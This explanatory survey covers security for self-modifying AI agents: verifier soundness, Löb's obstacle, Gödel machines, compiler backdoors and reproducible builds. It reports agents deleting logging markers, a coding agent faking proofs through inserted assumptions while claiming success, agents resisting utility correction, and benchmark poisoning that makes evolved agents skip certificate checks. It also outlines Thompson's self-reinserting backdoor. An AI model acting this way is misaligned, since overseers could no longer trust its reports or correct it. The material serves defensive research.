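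The verifier originally accepted no proofs from outside, and its own reasoning is crude. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that it rejects. The program has a buffer of 800 bytes. It writes *u* bytes at the start, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and then at most 800 − *u* bytes after them. The second write can't go past byte *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each quantity and forgets how they are related, so it calculates

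[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

and rejects the program because 1,600 is more than 800.

Two research projects fix such cases with proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't establish that a program is safe, it outputs the condition that would make the program unsafe, and a solver outside the kernel tries to prove that condition impossible. The proof for the buffer program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Such proofs let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

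### The record of the eBPF verifier

An admission check is itself a program, and attackers look for mistakes in it. In 2020 a contestant at the hacking competition Pwn2Own used an error in the verifier's range calculations to gain full control of an Ubuntu machine from an ordinary user account. Researchers have since applied formal methods to this part of the verifier. Linux 6.18, for instance, includes a new multiplication routine, which *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) formalises in a proof assistant.

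Adding proofs moved the problem to the proof checker. Cai and colleagues set out to formalise one of the two research projects' checkers, which was about 5,000 lines of C, and found 13 bugs. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some kinds of proof step it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel. Kleppmann's argument doesn't cover this checker because it was neither verified nor especially small.

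The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe condition is impossible. In tests on 1,891 certificates, it accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid certificates that the old one had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries, and it runs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. The trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the verifier that writes down the condition. If the verifier writes down the wrong condition, a correct proof about it does not show that the code is safe.

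The verifier can also accept buggy programs when its calculations are correct. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug in accepted programs and reports nine real cases, eight of which developers have fixed. In the worst case, a program that copied file names out of the kernel also copied about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory with each one. The verifier had checked that the copy would fit in its destination, but it could not determine where the file name ended.

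In a self-modifying system, these failures need different repairs. A better checker would have stopped the forged proofs, but preventing the leak of file names would have required someone to think of an extra rule.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that verifying self-modifying systems is hopeless because of Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

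No detector can determine for every program whether it ever leaks a password. For any program P, one can build a program Q that runs P with its output switched off and then leaks the password. Q leaks the password exactly when P finishes, so a detector that worked on every program could also be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

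The theorem rules out a perfect detector for all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and Myreen's compiler is a particular program with a proof. Nor does it rule out an admission check, which can afford to turn down programs it can't settle. Write accept(p) if the check lets program p in. Security requires only that

accept(p) ⇒ safe(p)

By Rice's theorem, no check that always gives an answer can satisfy the stronger condition, accept(p) ⇔ safe(p). A check that rejects every program satisfies the weaker condition, accept(p) ⇒ safe(p), but a more useful check accepts programs that come with a valid proof of safety. The search for a proof may never end, but checking an existing proof does, and Keel's running time is linear in the size of its input.

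The theorem implies that any sound check that always produces a result will reject some safe changes. The program with the 800-byte buffer was safe but was rejected until somebody supplied a proof. For the repair company, this means losing a few improvements a month, which is much less harmful than installing a bad change.

The theorem places the same limit on self-modifying programs as on other programs, because a fixed interpreter can run any self-modifying program by holding the changing code as data. The harder case is a change to the checker itself, because the old checker must then verify its replacement.

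### Choosing a safe moment

A change that passes every check can still do damage if it is applied at the wrong moment. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in work on dynamic software updating, which replaces parts of a program without stopping it.

A web shop might have one function, *clean*, that tidies up what a customer typed and another, *store*, that writes it to the database. In the old version, *store* disarms any database commands hidden in the text. The new version moves that job to *clean*. Each version is safe on its own, but if the update arrives after the old *clean* has run and before the new *store* starts, neither function disarms the text, and an attacker's command reaches the database.

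The simplest rule is to replace a function only while no thread is in the middle of running it. The rule doesn't help the web shop, since neither function is running at the dangerous moment. Live patching in the Linux kernel can switch a task to the new code once none of the replaced functions are on its call stack, so patch writers have to look out for such cases. In a more careful approach, programmers mark safe update points where no job is half done, such as the top of the loop that picks up the next request. They also write a routine that converts the old version's data into the form the new version expects.

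The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly avoids the problem because each child starts as a separate program. The Gödel Agent faces the full problem because it replaces its own functions while running. The repair company's agent has a natural update point at night, between jobs, but the company still needs the conversion step because the new version will read notes the old one wrote.

### What cheaper proof changes

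Until recently, the main objection to requiring a proof for each change was that formal verification took years of expert effort, far too slow for an agent that changes every night. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

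The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the researchers converted these tests into formal specifications. The new theorems cover every input below 64 MB, rather than only the inputs somebody tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

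Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, so confidence in the result has to come from the checker and the statement of the theorem.

A faulty compiler can't invalidate a proof about compiled code. But RISC-V is relatively simple, and most servers use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from beginning to end. Two security firms produced the proof with the help of frontier models.

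Each proof applies to only one exact version of a program, so when a self-modifying system's updater edits a library, it invalidates the proof and has to supply a new one. The difficulty now is how much computation the new proof takes, which depends largely on how much of the old proof the updater can reuse after a small edit. Requiring a proof before accepting a change looks practical for the parts of a harness that are ordinary software, such as the installer, the permission checks and the code that logs tool calls.

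The rule has to cover assumptions as well as proofs. Vaughan (2026) recounts an experiment with SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language made for verification. When the coding agent couldn't prove something, it inserted statements that made the prover assume it, and reported success. An updater under pressure to get changes accepted could learn to do the same, and the evaluator would see a proof that passes. The company would have to set the list of permitted assumptions in advance and keep the updater from changing it.

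Even a valid proof covers only what its model includes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that any Lean program needs.

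### Rules that nobody has written down

As proofs become easier to produce, the harder part is working out what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Succinct's blog post *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a case that supports this. The company's engineers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and audit them, and found this harder than getting the proofs.

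The 123 libraries avoided most of this work because "doesn't crash" is a ready-made specification that suits nearly any program. Many security rules have no such ready-made specification. Logic bugs conflict with implicit rules about how software should behave, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). For example, the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted its own logging markers ran normally, so requiring a proof that it never crashes would not have kept it out. Stopping it would have required a rule, written beforehand, that every tool call must leave a marker. That rule is precise and probably provable, but the system's designers would have had to recognize that it was worth stating.

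Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the general point about TLA+, a language for specifying systems: to verify a property, one needs a property to verify. This is hardest for a model's learned parameters. Researchers can state some exact properties of a neural network *f*, for example that small changes to an input *x* never change the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

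Researchers have proved such statements for small networks. But the repair company wants to know that its model won't write vulnerable code or follow instructions hidden in a bug report, and nobody has a formula for either. Whether code is vulnerable depends on what it is for, and whether a sentence in a bug report is an instruction or a description depends on what the sentence means.

The company can still prove properties of the software around the model, such as that the installer never writes outside the skills folder, whatever text the model produces, and that no skill runs without passing the admission check. These proofs would not rule out harmful advice in the folder, such as a note telling the agent to turn off certificate checks when a download fails.

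## Proofs by which a system trusts its own successor

An admission check can screen any number of later versions, as long as nobody changes the check. Some designs let the system replace everything, including the check. The current version then has to approve a successor whose later decisions it can't foresee. Theorists have worked out when a proof can justify that approval and what the proof has to assume.

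### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace both parts.

The search starts from axioms that the designer writes into the first version. They cover:

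- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- ordinary arithmetic, probability and the handling of text strings
- the machine's own starting code, bit by bit
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life

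Before a rewrite at time *t*, the machine must prove a target theorem of the form

u(switch at time *t*) > u(don't switch at time *t*)

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the utility of not switching includes everything the search could still find. Schmidhuber uses this to derive his optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, starting a proven rewrite has higher utility than waiting for another one. The utility of switching also includes the effects of any rewrites the new version will make.

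The design has one clear security strength, which is that only one subroutine can start a rewrite and the instructions for building proofs can't add an invalid step. An outsider who can only send inputs can't insert a false theorem, although in the reward example above, whoever controls the two input bits controls the reward.

However, the guarantee depends on the hardware axioms. The machine can use the observed contents of its own memory as facts in a proof. Suppose an attacker flips a bit from 0 to 1 that, according to the axioms, can't change. The machine can then prove that the bit is 0 and observe that it is 1. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine can prove that any rewrite is useful.

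Nobody has run a full Gödel machine at a useful scale, partly because its search for proofs takes so long. The machine tries out small programs that generate proofs and gives longer ones less time. With K possible instructions, a program of length *l* gets a K⁻ˡ share of the time. If there are 50 possible instructions and the right program is 10 instructions long, the search takes about 50¹⁰ steps, or 10¹⁷, for every step that program needs. At a billion steps a second, that is about three years per step.

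Language models have made this part much easier, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show. The optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher. The axioms are now the bigger problem. To prove that a rewrite will be useful, the machine needs a formal description of the world it works in. The repair company would have to write down, as axioms, what kinds of bug report its customers will send. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related objection that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on arbitrary prior probabilities that the agent has to assume.

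### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

Even an agent with perfect axioms and unlimited time faces a further difficulty in approving a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a pattern that repeats like tiles.

Suppose the repair agent reasons in a theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because they will depend on bug reports that nobody has written yet. All it knows is that the successor will take action *b* only if T proves Safe(*b*). To conclude that the successor is safe, the agent has to prove in T, for every *b*:

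if T proves Safe(*b*), then Safe(*b*)

This looks harmless, since hardly anyone would use T without believing it. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it fails. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for a statement φ only when it can already prove φ.

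The derivation needs three facts, which hold for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, the method produces a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The proof then goes as follows:

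1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Reasoning inside T, suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, facts (a) and (b) give □(□L → φ).
3. Fact (c) gives □□L. With step 2 and fact (b), this gives □φ.
4. By step 1, φ follows. T has now proved □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By fact (a), T proves □L.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

The seven steps work for any sentence φ. Suppose a new script leaks passwords, and let φ be the sentence "this script leaks no passwords". If T includes a rule that everything it proves is true, the seven steps produce a valid proof of this false sentence, and the admission check accepts the script. An attacker wouldn't need to find a bug in the checker, because the flaw would be in the axioms.

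Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, that applies to proof searches that stop at length *k*, provided *k* is large enough. The theorem is useful in that paper because it implies that a program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate ends up cooperating with a copy of itself.

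### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the statement that whatever Tₙ proves is true. Then Tₙ₊₁ can prove that Tₙ is sound without conflicting with Löb's theorem. An agent that starts with T₃₆₅ can begin a chain of one approved successor a night for a year, but the last successor has only T₀ and can't approve another. Each version can also prove less than the one before, which is odd for a system meant to improve. However, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct endless chains of agents in which no agent's deductive power falls below a floor set at the start.

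Another approach weakens the logic so that Löb's proof no longer works. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that don't always know whether they know something. Their beliefs need not satisfy fact (c), so step 3 fails. However, the resulting logic describes belief rather than proof. If a theory includes arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, fact (c) is a theorem and can't be dropped, so this approach doesn't help a proof checker such as Lean.

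An agent could also settle for judging its successor very probably safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

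The drawback is that small doubts add up. If a system replaces itself every night and each successor has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of a year's successors are safe is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Attackers make this worse because they look for the one unsafe case in a thousand and then exploit it repeatedly.

### Reflection in higher-order logic

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) keep full proofs but need stronger axioms. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic of several proof assistants, including HOL4, which they used. They use one copy of HOL, the "outer" one, to study another, the "inner" one, as a mathematical object. They aim to prove in outer HOL that if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ is true.

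Earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, where a model is a collection of objects that the sentences could be about. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds a model in which each inner term stands for a copy of the corresponding outer object. If φ is true in that model, φ is also true outside it.

Building the model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. If the ordinary axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that such a size exists. The assumption is available in outer HOL but not in inner HOL, so the method works only once.

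To repeat it, they use a technique called model polymorphism, which an earlier report by Fallenstein and Nate Soares introduced. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents that work as a way to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. Let C(*t*) mean that *t* of these cardinals exist, nested inside each other. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The installer accepts *v* only with a proof that

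for all *t*: C(*t*) → Safe(*t*, *v*)

Going from "inner HOL proves this" to "this is true" uses up one cardinal, so the old version, *v*₀, can conclude only that

for all *t*: C(*t* + 1) → Safe(*t*, *v*)

But installing *v* also uses up one update. If every *v* that *v*₀ can install is safe for *t* updates, then *v*₀ is safe for *t* + 1, provided its own behaviour before the update is safe. This gives C(*t* + 1) → Safe(*t* + 1, *v*₀), the same form as the condition the installer started with. The two losses cancel, so each successor can use the same rule as its predecessor.

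This approach requires C(*t*) to hold for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it does if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is an even stronger assumption, though not an unusual one in set theory. Most people who run a company's servers would accept the risk of an error in the set theory, since an error in the definition of Safe is much more likely.

The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof, and it treats Safe as a placeholder for any property someone wants to prove. It produces the reflection principles but doesn't verify a working self-replacing system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the two researchers ran into engineering difficulties they hadn't expected from the theory, mostly because of how HOL handles types, and that they planned to build toy agents next.

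### When an outside checker is enough

A company can avoid nearly all of this by keeping the proof checker outside the system. The checker runs on a separate machine that the updater can't write to, and each new version comes with a proof that it obeys a fixed rule. People decide once that the checker is sound, and the same checker is used for every later change, so no one needs a proof in T that T itself is sound.

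Fallenstein and Kumar describe this arrangement for an operating system that replaces itself. Each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a simple text comparison confirms that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working system with the same division. The agent rewrites its own workflow and tools for proving theorems, while a trusted copy of Lean determines which proofs are accepted. Cai and colleagues also relied on Lean when they used AI tools to help write Keel, their certificate checker for the Linux kernel, and its soundness proof.

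The proof has to cover everything the new version may do. If the new version contains a small checker of its own and runs any script that passes it, the proof has to establish, in the outside checker's logic, that the inner checker is sound. This is possible for Keel because Lean's logic is far stronger than Keel's rules. If the inner checker used all of Lean's logic, Löb's obstacle would return.

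*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves, as a counterpart to Rice's theorem, that no program that always gives an answer can approve every real improvement and nothing else. An outside checker that approves only real improvements will therefore reject some of them.

The arrangement runs into trouble when the checker itself needs replacing. How much trouble depends on the reason.

A proof checker can approve a replacement that is only meant to be faster. The theorem prover Milawa allows such a swap after a proof that the old checker would have accepted everything the new one accepts. This proof compares two programs and doesn't have to show that the old checker's own proofs are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. Schmidhuber gives a similar example of an easy target theorem, which involves doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines.

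Milawa's condition is too strict if the new checker is meant to prove more than the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would again involve reflection and large cardinals.

If the old checker has a bug, its approval of a successor may be worthless. The faulty kernel checker that Cai and colleagues examined accepted forged proofs, and such a checker could also accept one in favour of a malicious replacement. They used Lean to prove the soundness of the replacement checker, Keel, without relying on the old one. A company with a faulty checker needs someone with the authority to replace it by hand, and that person becomes part of the trusted base.

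*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a tower of checks. Each level has a gate that admits a change only with a proof, and the gate's policy can change only through the gate one level up. In Amin's prototype, a program can redefine what it means to apply a number to arguments, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate admits this change because Lean confirms that existing programs behave as before, but it rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The policies can change, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, stays fixed. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

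### Which agents keep their goals

A checker enforces a rule against whatever the updater proposes. Theorists have also examined whether an agent would choose to change its own goals in the first place. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts, something it does in the world and a choice of its own next policy or utility function. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

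- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts how its modified self will really act.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can change its utility function to "return 1", the highest possible score in every situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest play scores an average of 0.5 per step, and an agent that no longer cares about chess scores 0.1 by the original measure. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant score of *r* per step is worth *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r* in total.

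| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic agent's 1.4 is 0.5 for the current step plus 0.9 for all later steps. Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to "return 1" is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy adopts only policies whose actions are also optimal by its original utility function.

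This last result improves on earlier work, which had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. It assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that its beliefs and utility function don't depend on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The result covers only the actions the agent chooses, so a later policy may behave badly in situations those choices would never lead to.

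The model has no attacker. Everitt and colleagues state that they consider only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes made by others. This leaves out the main case for security, and the model's assumptions are natural targets. Someone who tampers with the agent's memory violates the integrity assumption. Someone who issues a command in the agent's name can put it in a situation its own choices would never have produced, where the theorem gives no guarantee. A poisoned bug report can mislead the agent about what a modification will do.

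The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent falsifying what it observes. A realistic chess agent won't edit its utility function, but it might edit the chessboard program so that it always appears to win. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted its logging markers did something similar, leaving the scoring function unchanged but giving it false evidence.

A realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers made a mistake in its utility function and want to fix it, the agent counts the change as a loss. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem, along with the risk that the agent will modify itself so that it stops learning or exploring. A security team would have the same trouble installing a fix that changed what the agent values.

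### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark, and most later systems do the same. This made self-improvement possible in practice and also allowed changes that no proof would have supported at the time, such as weak versions that later produced strong descendants.

The biggest loss in relying on tests instead of a proof is coverage of untested inputs. If a new version passes all 200 of the repair company's tests, and these are a random sample of its work, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). That may be good enough for ordinary bugs, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

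Testing also omits the future consequences that Schmidhuber's target theorem took into account. A benchmark score measures how one version performs when tested, not what it will do when it edits itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, reports that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to its potential to produce better descendants. If scores don't reliably predict that, there is little reason to expect them to predict whether the descendants will keep their safeguards.

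The loss to security was smaller than it might seem, because the Gödel machine's theorem concerns utility, not security. If the utility function ignores leaked passwords, the machine could prove that a rewrite is optimal and then leak them.

Some researchers have tried to recover part of the guarantee with statistics. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, let the updater propose changes however it likes but confirm each one with a separate test, under an error budget for the system's whole life. If change number *i* has a chance of at most δᵢ of getting through without being an improvement, the chance that this ever happens is at most

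δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

A company that wants this total to stay below 5% could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on. By the tenth change the limit is about 0.005%, so later improvements need much more evidence. Wu and colleagues state that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. It covers only the chosen evaluation objective, and it holds only if the confirmation tests are valid, which they aren't if an attacker has tampered with them.

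Another problem is that an updater free to try enough variants will eventually find one that passes by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that a gain on validation data isn't enough unless the range of models the agent can reach stays bounded relative to the amount of data. A system that keeps inventing new ways to modify itself may exceed that bound.

The company can also combine testing with proof. It can test whether a change makes its agent better at fixing bugs, and require a proof that the change keeps the installer confined to the skills folder. Proving that a change is useful would require axioms about customers and their bug reports, while a proof about the installer requires only axioms about the software and the machine it runs on.

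## Hidden faults that pass from one version to the next

A proof about an installer's source code is worth little if the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, adds behavior that isn't in the source. Engineers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and build each version with the previous one, so it descends from earlier versions much as a self-modifying agent does. Security researchers have known since the 1970s that a fault can pass from one compiler version to the next without appearing in the current source code.

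### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which builds the attack from two simpler tricks.

One is a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra text and print that too.

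The other relies on information that survives only in the compiled program. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add `\v` to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each compiled version passes it on to the next.

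The attack passes on a backdoor in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and, while compiling it, inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second piece that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces, using the self-printing trick.
3. The attacker compiles this source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result.
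4. The attacker restores the original source.

A compiler can be infected even when its source code shows nothing wrong. Rebuilding it from that source doesn't help, because the infected compiler does the rebuilding and inserts the malicious code again.

Write c(s, C) for the program that compiler C produces from source s. Let s be the clean source, A the honest compiler and M the infected one. Then

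c(s, A) = A  and  c(s, M) = M

A clean compiler and one that passes on a hidden fault both reproduce themselves exactly from the same clean source. A user who recompiles the compiler and gets an identical file still doesn't know which one they have.

The attack takes little code. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), a post on the programming blog research!rsc, goes through Thompson's original program, which has 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and runs it on an emulated 1970s Unix. The clean compiler takes up 10,724 bytes and the infected one 12,918. When the infected compiler is used to rebuild the compiler from clean source, the result is again 12,918 bytes. Another group at Bell Labs once copied an infected compiler from Thompson and noticed the problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

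### Compiling twice with a second compiler

The main defence is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out and proved it correct under stated assumptions. It needs a second compiler T for the same language. To check a suspect compiler X with published source s:

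1. Confirm that X reproduces itself, so that c(s, X) = X. If it doesn't, something uncontrolled is affecting the build.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result, c(s, B), with X, byte by byte.

B and X are different files because T translates the source in its own way. If X is clean, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave identically. Given the same input s, they should produce the same output, which makes c(s, B) equal to X. If X is infected, it can't insert anything, because it never runs in steps 2 and 3. The result is then a clean compiler that differs from X, so the comparison fails.

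Two compilers almost never produce the same file from the same source, and the method doesn't require them to. Wheeler compares it to compiling a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will produce different machine code, but both programs should print 4.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- T contains nothing that corrupts this particular compilation. It may be malicious in other ways.
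- T understands the programming language in the way that s requires.
- The compiler that s describes always gives the same output for the same input.
- The machines, the comparison tool and the way of obtaining the files are sound.

The third assumption applies only to the compiler under test (or to its parent, if a different compiler built it). On his web page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, Wheeler notes that T may behave randomly. He adds that the defender can choose T after the attack has happened, which makes it hard for an attacker to prepare.

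The comparison can fail even when nobody has attacked the compiler. This happened when Wheeler first tried it on a small C compiler called tcc, as he reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a paper he originally presented in 2005. The files didn't match because tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers incorrectly, and because it stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space and left the last two bytes unset. Once he had worked around both problems, the files were identical. His later tests included GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and a small compiler that had been deliberately infected.

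A match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source. The source itself may openly contain a backdoor, so somebody still has to read it. Wheeler also warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in the source of version 2 and is removed from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the backdoor persists in the compiled program, and an auditor who reads only the latest source will miss it.

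### Builds that anyone can repeat

An attacker can also alter an ordinary program while a company builds it, without touching the compiler. Attackers did this to SolarWinds Orion, and the resulting breach, reported in 2020, reached several branches of the US government. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how to defend against such attacks by making builds reproducible, which means that the same source, tools and dependencies always give bit-for-bit identical files, no matter who runs the build or where. Independent people can then build the program and compare its fingerprint with that of the official version.

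Ordinary builds fail this test for mundane reasons. Many tools write the current date into their output, or the name of the folder they ran in. Others process files in whatever order the disk returns them. The Linux distribution Debian looks for such cases by building each package twice in environments that differ in more than 30 ways, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. In 2021, over 95% of its more than 30,000 packages passed.

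In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced a block on new packages that can't be reproduced, which now stay out of the collection that becomes the next release. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* puts the share of successfully reproduced packages there above 98%. (The two percentages come from different tests. The newer one compares rebuilt packages with the files Debian actually distributes.)

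Reproducibility only protects users if someone repeats the build, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) finds that very few independent verifiers exist. It also doesn't stop Thompson's attack, because builders who all use the same infected compiler get the same infected file, with matching fingerprints. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends adding bootstrappable builds, which start from a program small enough for people to inspect and use it to build all the other tools.

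### A poisoned benchmark in place of a poisoned compiler

Roesner and Kohno tested whether something like the compiler attack works on coding agents that write their own successors. Their attacker controls only the benchmark.

The main fault they tried to plant is a skipped certificate check in code that opens secure web connections. The check confirms that the program has reached the right server. Without it, someone in between can pose as the server and read or change the data. The page still loads, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem.

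The experiment used two benchmarks of five tasks each. Properly written code could pass the clean benchmark, but only code that skipped the certificate check could pass the poisoned one. After evolving on one benchmark for several generations, an agent received ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks involved ordinary public addresses with valid certificates and gave no reason to skip the check.

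The experiments covered the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), SICA and Hyperagents, running on three language models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions in each run were vulnerable.

| System | Model | Poisoned runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DGM, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
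| DGM, with a changed prompt | Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | None reported |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

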